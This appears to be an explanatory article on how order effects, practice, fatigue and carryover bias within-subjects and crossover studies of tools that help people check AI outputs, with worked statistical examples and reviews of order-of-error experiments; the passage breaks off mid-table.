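# Order effects and carryover in human studies of AI oversight tools

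## What the studies measure and how testing a person twice can distort them

AI systems produce answers, reports and code that people have to check before acting on them. An oversight tool is anything that developers or researchers show a person to help them judge an AI's output, such as an explanation, a confidence score, a critique from another AI or a debate between two AI systems. To learn whether a tool helps, researchers run experiments in which people judge outputs with and without it. Often the same person does both, so the study needs fewer participants. But the order in which participants see the things being compared can change the results, which is called an order effect.

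### A simple experiment and its outcomes

In an example experiment, a participant reads forty questions, each with an AI's answer, and judges whether each answer is correct. Half of the answers are wrong. For twenty of the questions, the participant also sees the AI's explanation, a short paragraph of reasons. For the other twenty, the participant sees only the answer. "With explanations" and "without explanations" are the two conditions, each block of twenty is a period, and the outcome is the percentage of answers the participant judges correctly.

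*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared two interfaces for checking the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on the web by itself. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's final answers were right. Each person judged four answers in an interface that listed the agent's steps and four in a new one that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The researchers concluded that the new design had not meaningfully improved accuracy.

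Studies usually measure decision accuracy of this kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 16 of them reported decision accuracy. Researchers use the same measure for other tools. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it.

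Accuracy can hide how people use the AI's answers, so many studies also measure reliance, which is how far a person follows the AI, rightly or wrongly. A participant who accepts a wrong answer over-relies on the AI, and one who rejects a right answer under-relies on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with a language model's responses and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. If the explanations in the forty-question experiment led people to accept ten more of every hundred right answers and ten more of every hundred wrong ones, accuracy would not change, because half of the answers are wrong. With fewer wrong answers in the set, the same behavior would raise accuracy and look like an improvement. Researchers choose the mix of right and wrong answers.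 *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) over-sampled the AI's errors to study over-reliance.

Simulatability is a different skill, the ability to predict what the model will output. To measure it, a researcher would hide the AI's answer and ask the participant to guess it. Someone can predict the model's answers well and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

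Studies also collect ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and images of the factors behind a model's predictions, with and without a language model's explanation. Participants rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its predictions on five-point scales. Explanations raised the ratings by 0.35 points for understanding and 0.26 for trust. Such ratings are easy to collect but are weak evidence of behavior. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, or rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice.

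Studies also usually measure time and confidence. The 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) checked claims faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine, at similar accuracy, but they over-relied on wrong explanations. More worryingly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who mistook a wrong answer for a right one were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7, than with the old one, averaging 3.64.

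### Testing each person once or twice

In a between-subjects design each participant meets one condition only. In a within-subjects design each participant meets two or more. When researchers also assign participants at random to different sequences, meaning different orders of the conditions, the within-subjects design is a crossover, written AB/BA for two conditions. In the forty-question experiment the choice looks like this:

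| Design | Participants | First twenty answers | Last twenty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | One half | With explanations | With explanations |
| Between-subjects | Other half | Without | Without |
| Crossover | One half | With explanations | Without |
| Crossover | Other half | Without | With explanations |

A mixed design varies some factors between people and others within each person. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), one group worked without AI, a second saw the AI's recommendations, and a third saw recommendations with explanations. The third group saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the study.

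Researchers test people twice mainly because people differ so much from one another. One careful participant may judge 85% of the answers correctly and a hurried one 55%, whatever the experimenter shows them. If chance puts a few more careful people in one group, the imbalance can easily hide a real effect of four or five points. A within-subjects design compares each person's scores across conditions. MacKenzie, in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, notes that a meticulous or reckless person will probably stay that way in every condition, so the remaining differences have more to do with the conditions.

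The data of Truss and colleagues show how much precision a study can gain by testing each person twice. They estimated the effect on trust from everyone's two blocks and again from first blocks only, which is a between-subjects comparison. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.112 points with first blocks only and 0.059 with both, in a model that let the effect vary from person to person. The error was nearly twice as large with first blocks only, whereas halving the data would by itself increase it by a factor of about 1.4.

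Comparing two conditions between subjects also takes twice as many people for the same number of observations, even before counting any precision gained by testing each person in both conditions (Greenwald, 1976, *Within-Subjects Designs*). Each extra person needs recruiting, briefing and training. This is a modest expense for crowdworkers, but there may be too few specialists. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) gives the example of venture capitalists, and the same applies to the doctors or engineers whose oversight of AI matters most. About 30% of the papers surveyed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) use within-subjects designs, typically with fewer participants.

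Testing a person twice can distort the comparison if the session itself changes how they perform. Suppose the explanations are useless, but participants judge 70% of answers correctly in the first block and, through experience alone, 75% in the second. If everyone works without explanations first, the explanations will appear to add five points, more than the difference between the two agent interfaces. A company might adopt the tool on that evidence, and its reviewers might check less carefully because they have it. If people instead tire and lose five points in the second block, a tool that adds five points will seem to do nothing, and the company may drop it.

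### Five distortions

Practice is improvement over a session that would occur whatever the conditions were. In the running example, a participant does better at judging the second twenty answers because the question format has become familiar. Something similar seems to have happened to the understanding ratings of Truss and colleagues. Explanations raised understanding by 0.455 points among people who began without them, but by only 0.247 among people who began with them. The researchers suggest that people who first struggled unaided gained more from the help. A simpler reading is that ratings rose over the session regardless of condition. The researchers' averages imply that ratings both with and without explanations were about a tenth of a point higher in the second block than in the first, which is enough to account for the gap between the two figures.

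Fatigue works in the opposite direction from practice. By the thirty-fifth answer, a tired participant may skim and click "correct" just to finish. Both effects can occur in the same session, and the results show only their net effect. Long sessions make fatigue more likely, which is one reason Truss and colleagues did not test every combination of task and chart type.

Carryover is the effect of an earlier condition on later results. For example, a participant who reads twenty explanations might notice that the AI gets dates wrong, and keep checking dates after the explanations are removed. Unlike practice, carryover depends on which condition came first. There is good reason to expect it with explanations. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who saw only an AI's explanations scored 0.342 on a measure of learning, compared with 0.138 for people who got minimal feedback,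 and a replication with 270 participants supported the result. Carryover can also make later performance worse. MacKenzie describes how skill on one keyboard layout interferes with typing on another. Similarly, a participant who has come to rely on explanations might be worse at judging answers without them than someone who never had any. If one condition affects later results more than the other does, this is called differential carryover.

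Some researchers want to measure this aftereffect. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested people before and after AI help to see what they had learned, and gave each person only one kind of help.

A comparison effect is a difference in ratings that appears only because the participant has seen both alternatives. For example, after a block of answers with explanations, a participant might distrust answers without them, even though those answers would have seemed fine to someone who had never seen an explanation. Greenwald calls this sensitization and adds that people who notice what is changing may guess the researcher's hypothesis and respond to that. His example is a worker in a productivity study whose room gets lighter and darker at intervals.

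The trust ratings of Truss and colleagues fit this description. The overall gain was 0.26 points, but the first-block gain, from people who had not yet seen the alternative, was only 0.10. The second-block gain must therefore have been about 0.4. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 95% confidence interval for the first-block gain runs from −0.13 to 0.32, which includes the overall estimate. The researchers attribute the loss of significance to low precision.

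Whether a comparison effect is an error also depends on the question the study is meant to answer. Greenwald objects to treating between-subjects results as the standard of truth, because seeing only one condition is also a context. Newspaper readers, for instance, see credible and less credible sources side by side, so an experiment that shows participants both may be more realistic. By the same reasoning, a within-subjects study suits a buyer choosing between two interfaces, while a between-subjects study is probably more relevant to a reviewer who will use one interface every day.

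Participants can remember items when the same material appears in both conditions. A participant may recognize a question from the first block, remember judging the answer wrong, and repeat that judgment without rereading it. Truss and colleagues showed the same seven charts and images in both blocks, so people who began with explanations could remember the explanations when they later saw the items without them. Using different questions in each condition avoids this problem, but one set may be harder, so researchers have to vary which set goes with which condition, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did.

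### The order of conditions and the order of items

Two kinds of order are easy to confuse. The order of conditions is whether a participant works first with explanations or without them. The order of items is the sequence of questions within a block, which also determines when the AI's right and wrong answers appear. If the AI makes three blatant errors in a block of twenty questions, a participant who sees them first may distrust every later answer, while one who sees them last has already accepted the other seventeen.

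Testing each person in a single condition (a between-subjects design) removes the effects of condition order but not of item order, because each person still sees the items in some sequence. Shuffling the items separately for each person spreads the order effects across items, but an early error can still affect that person's later judgments. Some experiments switch conditions from one item to the next instead of using blocks, which makes the two kinds of order effect harder to separate.

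### Counterbalancing and washout

Counterbalancing means spreading the possible sequences evenly over participants. With two conditions, half the participants start with explanations and half without, so each condition comes first equally often and gets an equal share of practiced and tired participants. With more conditions, the number of sequences grows quickly, so researchers often use a Latin square, a grid in which each row is one group's sequence and every condition appears once in each row and column. MacKenzie warns that in a simple three-by-three square, condition B comes directly after condition A in two of the three rows, so B may benefit from what people learned in A. A balanced square, in which every condition directly follows every other equally often, removes that advantage.

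Counterbalancing works well against a drift that is the same for everyone. It is much less reliable against carryover because, as Ho and Min stress, it assumes that each condition carries over equally to the next, which researchers cannot verify in advance. This assumption looks doubtful in the running example, since twenty explanations probably teach people more about the AI's weaknesses than twenty bare answers do. Practice can also cause problems. Greenwald notes that a treatment may work differently on beginners and on practiced people, and averaging over the two blocks would then mix two different effects. If the researcher wants to know about experienced users, one remedy is to train everyone until they stop improving and then start the comparison.

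A washout is a gap between periods that lets the effect of the first one fade. It suits drug research, where the body clears the drug, and Greenwald calls separation in time the chief means of reducing carryover. It works only if the effect is temporary. Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives the example of people who learn deep breathing for an experiment and then have to stop using it in the control condition. They may keep breathing deeply without noticing, even when told not to. After a week's break, someone checking an AI's answers would no longer be tired and would remember particular questions less clearly, but they would probably still remember the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, such as mixing up dates.

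## What counterbalancing removes and what it leaves

Statisticians usually analyze a crossover with a model in which each score is the sum of five parts:

score = person + period + condition + carryover from the previous condition + noise

The person term is a participant's general skill at the task. The period term covers practice, fatigue and anything else that changes everyone's scores equally between the first block and the second. The condition term is the effect of the tool while it is on the screen. Carryover is zero in the first block because no block comes before it. Noise is everything else, such as lucky guesses.

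### The usual estimate and its bias

Let P1 and P2 be the average unaided scores in the first and second blocks before any carryover, and let T be the effect of the tool. Let C-tool be the carryover from a block with the tool, and C-none the carryover from a block without it. The expected averages are then:

| Sequence | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | P1 + T | P2 + C-tool |
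| Unaided first | P1 | P2 + T + C-none |

To estimate the tool's effect, a researcher subtracts each participant's unaided score from the same person's score with the tool. The person term drops out, because it is in both scores. The researcher then averages the differences within each sequence and takes the midpoint of the two averages. Among tool-first participants the average difference is T + P1 − P2 − C-tool, and among the others it is T + P2 − P1 + C-none. The period terms have opposite signs and cancel at the midpoint, but the carryover terms remain:

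expected estimate = T − (C-tool − C-none) / 2

Koner (2024) also reports in a review, *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, that the estimate equals the true effect minus half the difference between the two carryovers.

Suppose people judge 60% of answers correctly without help, and the tool adds 10 points while they use it. Practice adds 4 points in the second block. People who use the tool first also learn from it, which adds 6 points to their later unaided work.

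| Sequence | First block | Second block | With tool minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 + 4 + 6 = 70 | 0 |
| Unaided first | 60 | 60 + 4 + 10 = 74 | 14 |

The midpoint of 0 and 14 is 7, so the study understates a ten-point effect by three points. If practice added 20 points instead of 4, the two differences would be −16 and 30, and the estimate would still be 7. Counterbalancing therefore removes the effect of practice from the estimate. Recruiting more people would make the researcher more confident in the estimate without correcting the three-point error.

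If an unaided first block also added 6 points to later work, the second group would score 80 in its second block and the estimate would be 10. But there is often no reason to expect equal carryover in both groups. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that when a drug is compared with a placebo, carryover is likely only in the group that takes the drug first. A comparison of a tool with no tool has much the same structure.

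### The direction of the error

The usual estimate is too low when people learn something from the tool and too high when the tool leaves them worse off. If people who had come to depend on the tool lost 6 points in their later unaided work, tool-first participants would score 70 and then 58, and the estimate would be 13. In *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, Shi and Ye (2023) show that when the estimate is too low, a test of whether a treatment is better than the alternative produces fewer false positives than its stated rate but misses more real effects. When the estimate is too high, the test passes useless treatments too often.

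Some statisticians find the problem less serious for significance tests than for estimates. Koner reports an argument by Willan and Pater (1986) that a treatment with no effect should usually have no carryover either, in which case carryover cannot create a false positive. They thought this held for psychological carryover in particular. The assumption is doubtful for oversight tools. Explanations might distract people as much as they help while they are on the screen, and still teach them which mistakes the AI tends to make. With a direct effect of zero and the same 6 points of later benefit, tool-first participants would score 60 and then 70, and the others 60 and then 64. The estimate would be −3, which would be statistically significant in a large enough study, so the tool would appear harmful even though it did no harm and taught participants something useful.

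Shi and Ye show that the bias does not depend on the additive model's assumption that everyone benefits equally from the tool. They assume only that participants were randomly assigned to sequences, and they count two carryovers: the effect of an earlier tool block on later unaided work, and its effect on later work with the tool. Both are relative to people who worked unaided in the first block. The estimate falls short by half the sum of the two carryovers, which in the example is half of 6 + 0, or 3. The second carryover matters if people get better at using explanations with experience, but an AB/BA study cannot show that improvement because nobody uses the tool in both blocks.

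Unequal groups can bias a counterbalanced comparison even when there is no carryover. Suppose the tool adds 10 points and practice adds 4 points to everyone's second session. If 30 participants start with the tool and 10 start without it, the average differences in the two groups are 6 and 14 points. The midpoint is the correct 10, but averaging all 40 people's differences gives 8, because the group with the smaller difference has three times as many people. Groups easily become unequal when people drop out or when researchers exclude careless participants.

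### What the second block compares

Ho and Min analyze the problem using potential outcomes, the scores a person would get under each possible treatment. The researcher sees only one of these scores. In the first block, an AB/BA study is an ordinary randomized experiment, so comparing the two groups gives an unbiased estimate of the tool's effect. The second block compares people who have the tool after working unaided with people who work unaided after having the tool, so the groups differ in their history as well as their current condition. No one in the study has the tool in both blocks or in neither.

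In the worked example, the first block's estimate is 70 − 60 = 10 and the second's is 74 − 70 = 4. Researchers often pool the blocks by regressing all the scores on condition and period. Ho and Min prove that the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two single-block estimates. Each block's weight is its share of the variation in condition that remains after the regression accounts for period and any measured characteristics of the participants. When the same people complete both blocks and the regression includes no such characteristics, each weight is one half, so the pooled estimate is again 7. The first-block estimate is sound, so the pooled estimate is sound if the second-block estimate is too.

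Ho and Min give three conditions under which it is. All three refer to a hypothetical participant who does the second block without having done the first.

The first condition is symmetric carryover, meaning that the average carryover is the same for both sequences. Carryover here is the difference between a participant's second-block score and the score the same person would have had as a newcomer, so it includes the effect of practice. In the example, a newcomer would score 70 with the tool and 60 without it. Carryover is 4 points for people who started unaided and 10 for people who started with the tool, and this difference of 6 lowers the second-block estimate of the tool's effect from 10 to 4.

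The second condition is ignorability at period two. Among people with the same measured characteristics and results up to that point, having the tool in the second block must be unrelated to how well they would have done there as newcomers. Random assignment ensures this at the start of a study, but the first block can undo it. In one of Ho and Min's examples, a trial of the diabetes drug Ozempic, people who take the drug in the first period become more active and stay active after they stop. In another, a cancer trial, the sickest patients in the control group die before the second period. In a study of AI oversight, dropout is the likelier problem. If impatient participants quit after a tedious unaided block, the people who go on to use the tool will be unusually patient.

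A researcher can adjust for such changes if the study measured them, but Ho and Min warn against also adjusting for the first-block score. Someone who scored 70 with the tool is probably weaker than someone who scored 70 without it, so matching people on that score would compare weaker tool-first participants with stronger unaided-first ones.

The third condition is parallel trends, which requires any change over time unrelated to the first block to affect scores equally with and without the tool. Ho and Min illustrate a violation with a problem-solving prompt that permanently changes how people approach later problems. That example seems to fit the first condition better, since a newcomer would never have seen the prompt. A clearer violation would be a second block with easier questions, on which the tool can't raise scores as much.

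### One set of averages, three explanations

The data from an AB/BA study cannot show which of these conditions has failed. The study yields four averages, and the ones in the worked example (70 and 70, 60 and 74) fit at least three different accounts:

| Account | Practice adds | Tool adds | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 4 | 10 | Using the tool first adds 6 to later unaided work |
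| Practiced people need the tool less | 10 | 10 in the first block, 4 in the second | None |
| Unequal groups | 7 | 7 | The tool-first group was 3 points better from the start |

The estimate of 7 is wrong on the first account, a correct average of two different effects on the second, and correct on the third. Koner explains the ambiguity by counting. Four averages contain three independent differences, and two of these are needed to estimate the effects of condition and period. Carryover, a change in the tool's effect between blocks and a difference between the groups can all contribute to the third, so the averages can't distinguish them. A larger sample makes the third account less plausible, because chance imbalances shrink, but it doesn't help separate the first two.

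A ceiling on scores is a common reason for an effect to shrink in the second block. *Cross-over trials*, a set of teaching notes by Bland, a professor of health statistics, describes a trial of a homeopathic remedy for mental fatigue in 86 volunteers. Many of them reached the highest possible score, 108. Bland notes that practice could bring nearly everyone to the ceiling by the second session, which would hide any difference between the treatments in that session. Easy questions could cause the same problem in a study of AI explanations.

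### Testing for carryover first

For many years the standard advice was to test for carryover and choose the analysis based on the result, a procedure from Grizzle's 1965 paper *The Two-Period Change-Over Design and Its Use in Clinical Trials*. The researcher adds each participant's two scores and compares the average totals of the two sequences. Each total contains one block with the tool and one without, so the averages should agree if there is no differential carryover. In the worked example they are 140 and 134, and the difference of 6 is the carryover. If the difference is statistically significant, the researcher discards the second block and reports the first-period estimate; otherwise, the researcher uses the usual estimate from both blocks.

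This looks prudent, and companies automated it. Senn (2020) recalls in *Testing Times* that the pharmaceutical company he joined in 1987 had a program that ran the whole sequence of tests.

The carryover test adds each person's two scores, which doubles the person term instead of removing it, so differences between people make carryover hard to detect. This weakness was clear early on, so statisticians usually ran the test at the 10% level instead of the standard 5%, which makes significance easier to reach but does not help much.

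The worked example has 20 participants in each sequence. Assume that underlying skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that chance adds noise to each block score with a standard deviation of another 10, which is about right for twenty right-or-wrong judgments. The formulas in Koner's review then give a standard error of 2.2 points for the usual estimate, 4.5 for the first-period estimate and 7.7 for the carryover. A true carryover of 6 points is smaller than its standard error, and the test would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly ten times as many participants.

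Peter Freeman described the other weakness, which took longer to find, in a 1989 paper, *The Performance of the Two-Stage Analysis of Two-Treatment, Two-Period Crossover Trials*. The carryover test and the first-period estimate both use the first-block scores, so the same chance imbalance between the groups can distort both. Suppose there is no carryover and the tool is useless, but chance puts more of the careful people in the tool-first group. That group's totals are higher, and if the gap is large enough, the test wrongly indicates carryover. The researcher then uses only the first block, where the same careful people make the tool look good. The usual estimate would have avoided this error because it compares each person with themselves. The procedure therefore switches to comparing the groups when they are most likely to be unbalanced.

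With the numbers above, a useless tool would appear to have an effect in more than a third of the studies that switch to the first block, instead of the 5% the researcher intended. Across all studies, the rate would be about 8%. Koner reports that Freeman's simulations showed too many false positives even without carryover, and that the excess grew as carryover increased.

Choosing the estimate based on a carryover test also biases the results. In the worked example, the true effect is 10 points. In about four studies in five, the test would miss the carryover, and the estimates would average 7. The rest would report first-period estimates averaging about 15, because the test tends to signal carryover when the tool-first group happens to be strong. Using the first period in every study, whatever the test showed, would give 10 on average.

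Freeman also found that confidence intervals from the two-stage procedure can contain the true effect far less often than their stated rate. Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, quote his verdict that the preliminary test is "too potentially misleading to be of practical use" and add that statisticians now widely accept this verdict. Researchers in applied fields have been slower to drop the procedure. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that it still appears more than thirty years after Freeman's paper.

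Koner describes a repair that Senn had proposed earlier. If the carryover test is run at the 10% level, the researcher should run the first-period test at 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. This controls the false positive rate but does not correct the estimates. In the example, the studies that switch to the first block would still report about 15 points on average instead of 10.

### A drug trial with the same pattern

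Bland reanalyzes a small trial that closely resembles the worked example. Twenty patients with Raynaud's phenomenon, in which the fingers temporarily lose their blood supply, counted their attacks during two weeks on the drug nicardipine and two weeks on a placebo.

| Sequence | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Nicardipine first | 24.0 attacks | 25.0 attacks (placebo) |
| Placebo first | 34.3 attacks | 22.3 attacks (nicardipine) |

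Nicardipine appears to prevent 10.3 attacks in the first period and only 2.7 in the second, which gives a pooled estimate of 6.5. Patients who had just stopped taking the drug did nearly as well on placebo as they had on the drug, and Bland interprets this as carryover. But the test for carryover gives a p-value of about 0.5, far from significant even at the 10% level, so a researcher following the two-stage rule would accept the pooled estimate.

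Bland doesn't trust the estimate and thinks it is probably too low. He still accepts the significant result (p = 0.045) as evidence that the drug works, because an ineffective drug would have nothing to carry over. That assumption is reasonable for nicardipine, but less so for a tool that people can learn from. The pattern could also be due to chance. The placebo-first group may simply have had worse symptoms, in which case 6.5 is the better estimate. Ten patients in each sequence are too few to tell which explanation is right.

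Comparing the two single-period estimates has the same problem. Ho and Min suggest this comparison as a first check for broken assumptions, but warn that the estimates may differ by chance or agree because two biases offset each other. The check is the old carryover test in another form. In the worked example, the two estimates differ by 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the difference in totals. The check may help describe the data, but a researcher who uses it to choose between analyses will repeat the error that Freeman found.

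Finding similar treatment effects in both periods is weak evidence against carryover, as an HIV-prevention trial reanalyzed by Shi and Ye shows. The trial randomly assigned 247 adolescent girls and young women to use a monthly vaginal ring for six months and then daily pills for six months, or the reverse. The share who used the product consistently was higher for the ring by 7.6 percentage points in the first period and 8.4 in the second. Shi and Ye conclude that carryover is unlikely to have changed the result much. But with about 120 people in each sequence, the margin of error on the difference between those two figures is more than 15 points either way, so their similarity is compatible with a good deal of carryover.

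### Relying on outside knowledge

Correcting the estimate for carryover does not work either. Adding back half of the estimated carryover, which in the example gives 7 + 3 = 10, just reproduces the first-period estimate, with all of its uncertainty. According to Koner, Grieve (1985) showed that in a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior beliefs, the best estimate of the treatment effect is also the first-period difference if the researcher claims to know nothing about carryover in advance. The second block helps only to the extent that the researcher has reason to believe carryover is small.

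That reason has to come from outside the study. In *The AB/BA crossover*, Senn concludes that any rational analysis of the design depends on assumptions about carryover, even if researchers measure participants again at the start of each period. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he compares the carryover test to a medical screening test, which no one should accept without asking how often it misses the disease, how often it raises false alarms and how common the disease is. By that standard, he considers the two-stage procedure nonsense, and he calls an adequate washout the only defense.

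Shi and Ye point out that a washout may fail when the carryover is behavioral, that is, when the first treatment changed what people do. Their example is a woman who gets used to a ring that needs no daily effort and then finds daily pills a burden. Habits of checking an AI's answers are closer to this case than to a drug that remains in the blood.

### Three or more conditions

Studies often compare several tools at once. Suppose that condition A shows the AI's answer alone, B adds an explanation, C adds a confidence score and D adds a critique by another AI. There are 24 possible sequences, but a Latin square needs only four. The table shows two such squares:

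| Group | Simple square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

*Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls such designs uniform. Period effects cancel in them, as they do in the AB/BA design.

The simple square has the flaw that MacKenzie warns about. The confidence score (C) comes directly after the explanation (B) in three of the four rows and first in the other. If the explanation adds 6 points to whatever condition comes next, the average for the confidence score condition rises by 4.5 points and no other average rises. A researcher could easily conclude that confidence scores help people when the benefit came from the explanations before them.

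The square on the right, a Williams design, avoids this. The statistician E. J. Williams published the method in 1949. To build the first row, the researcher writes A, then takes the remaining conditions alternately from the two ends of the list, which gives A, B, D, C. Each later row moves every letter in the row above one step along the alphabet, with D going back to A. The square is balanced because each condition comes directly after every other condition exactly once. One square is enough for an even number of conditions, but an odd number generally requires two, so a study with three conditions uses all six possible sequences.

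Carryover can still bias comparisons in a balanced design. In the Williams square, the 6 points carried over from the explanation fall once on each of the other three conditions and raise each of their averages by 1.5. Comparisons among those three are fair, but the explanation gets no such increase, so it looks 1.5 points worse than it should against each of them. The AB/BA design is balanced in the same sense, and it also makes the condition participants learn from look worse than it should.

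A researcher with four conditions can estimate carryover or balance it across conditions. In the Williams square, each condition follows each of the other three, so a regression that includes the previous condition can estimate carryover by comparing each person's scores across blocks. In an AB/BA study, everyone who does B in the second block did A first, and vice versa, so a regression on second-block scores cannot separate the effect of the current condition from that of the previous one. To balance carryover, the researcher can repeat the last block of the Williams square, so that the first group works through A, B, D, C, C. Each condition then also follows itself once, which makes the design strongly balanced. The 6 points now raise all four averages by 1.2, so the differences between conditions are correct.

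Both remedies depend on how carryover works. The standard model assumes it lasts one block and is the same whatever comes next. Koner gives examples where this fails. In consumer tests, a strongly disliked product can affect the ratings of several later ones. He also notes that a drug may carry over differently into a second dose of itself than into another drug. Carryover from explanations could also depend on what comes next, since what people learn from them about the AI's mistakes may help little while the explanations are still on the screen.

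What participants learn about an AI's mistakes probably also lasts longer than one block. If the explanation adds 6 points to every later block in the Williams square, the averages for the other three conditions each rise by 3 points. The explanation then looks 3 points worse than it should, the same shortfall as with two conditions. A regression that allows for carryover only from the previous block would still leave more than 2 of those 3 points of bias.

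## Experiments that change the order of an AI's successes and errors

The crossover model treats the questions in a block as interchangeable, but an AI's early errors may affect how people judge its later answers. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when people give too much weight to early information, and a recency effect when they give too much weight to the latest information. Researchers test for these effects by giving all participants the same items and varying only when the AI makes errors. Each participant works through one sequence, so these experiments are between-subjects.

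### Strengths first or weaknesses first

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked students to check whether the staff of a fictional restaurant followed a list of kitchen rules. Participants searched 30 cooking videos for evidence, using an AI tool that recognizes actions, objects and locations. One rule limited the use of pineapples to three days a week. To check it, a participant could search for pineapples, watch some of the videos and count the days. The tool recognized carrots well but pineapples poorly. Four rules depended on things the tool recognized poorly and four on things it recognized well. A ninth rule, in the middle of the list, was an attention check.

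Some participants saw the four rules that exposed the tool's weaknesses at the top of the list, and the others saw them at the bottom. About half of each group also saw explanations, which included the video segments behind each search result and the tool's confidence in what it had detected there. The researchers analyzed data from 110 people after excluding six who failed the attention check.

Participants who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. Order accounted for 5.8% of the variation in error that the other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.058). The groups differed by about half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Explanations, the oversight tool in this experiment, had no significant effect on error and did not significantly weaken the effect of order. But an experiment of this size could easily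 miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation, so the explanations may have helped or harmed performance a little.

After the task, participants estimated how accurately the tool recognized various things. Those who saw its weaknesses before its strengths underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognized well (partial eta squared 0.056) and were less confident in those estimates. This looks like primacy, since they had seen the strengths most recently. Estimates for the things it recognized poorly did not differ significantly between the two orders.

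The researchers conclude that people who started with the strengths came to trust the tool and then followed it into errors. The evidence for this is weaker. Among people who had explanations, the weaknesses-first group reported using them less (partial eta squared 0.030), but the analysis counted each person's ratings of three kinds of explanation as three separate observations, which probably overstates its precision. The number of searches per rule did not depend on order. Fatigue or haste could also explain the difference in mistakes, because the strengths-first group reached the rules on which the tool was least helpful at the end of the list. However, fatigue would not explain why the weaknesses-first group underrated the tool's strengths.

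*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes this experiment again rather than replicating it, and adds a conceptual model of how past experience shapes people's use of AI.

### Insects, experts and novices

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a highlighted region that supposedly explained it. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. One group saw all the right labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. About half the participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it.

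Every five images, participants rated their trust in the system so far. Among experts, average trust over the session was much higher when the right labels came first. Among novices, order made no significant difference. The difference among experts does not by itself show bias, because the average would differ even if nobody were biased. A participant who simply reported the percentage of right labels so far would average about 80% over the eight ratings with the right labels first and 17% with the wrong ones first.

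Judgments at the end of the session are a fairer test, because by then everyone has seen the same 40 labels. Experts who saw the right labels first estimated the system's accuracy as significantly higher than experts who saw the wrong ones first. On a longer trust questionnaire, the overall effect of order was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

The experts' trust also fell steeply when errors followed a good start, but it recovered only slightly when 19 correct labels in a row followed a bad one. Of the 27 experts who saw the errors first, only eight wrote that their trust had risen. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous." Such caution may be reasonable toward a system that is wrong more than half the time. The difference in accuracy estimates is harder to defend, since the system's actual accuracy was the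 same for both groups.

Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been unaffected by the order because they could not recognize the system's errors. If they took an early error for a correct answer, it would not have given them a bad first impression. The novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders.

### Correcting boxes around faces

Two studies of a different task found much less effect of order. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 images from a simulated face detector that made 18 errors. Its accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant over three rounds. People who could correct the detector trusted it less, but the order of its errors had no significant effect on their final trust.

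In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues ran two larger experiments on a similar task to test whether order effects would spoil the feedback people give when they correct an AI's explanations to improve it. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box marking where a fictitious AI model had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. A wrong box either missed the face or overlapped it by only a quarter.

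In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, and the model's box was correct in 24 of them. Half of the images were easy and half were hard, according to a pilot study. The model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half of the experiment to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. In the table, feedback accuracy is the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered, and agreement is the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered.

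| Model's accuracy | Feedback accuracy | Agreement with wrong boxes on hard images | Rating of the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, 40% to 80% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Constant, 60% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
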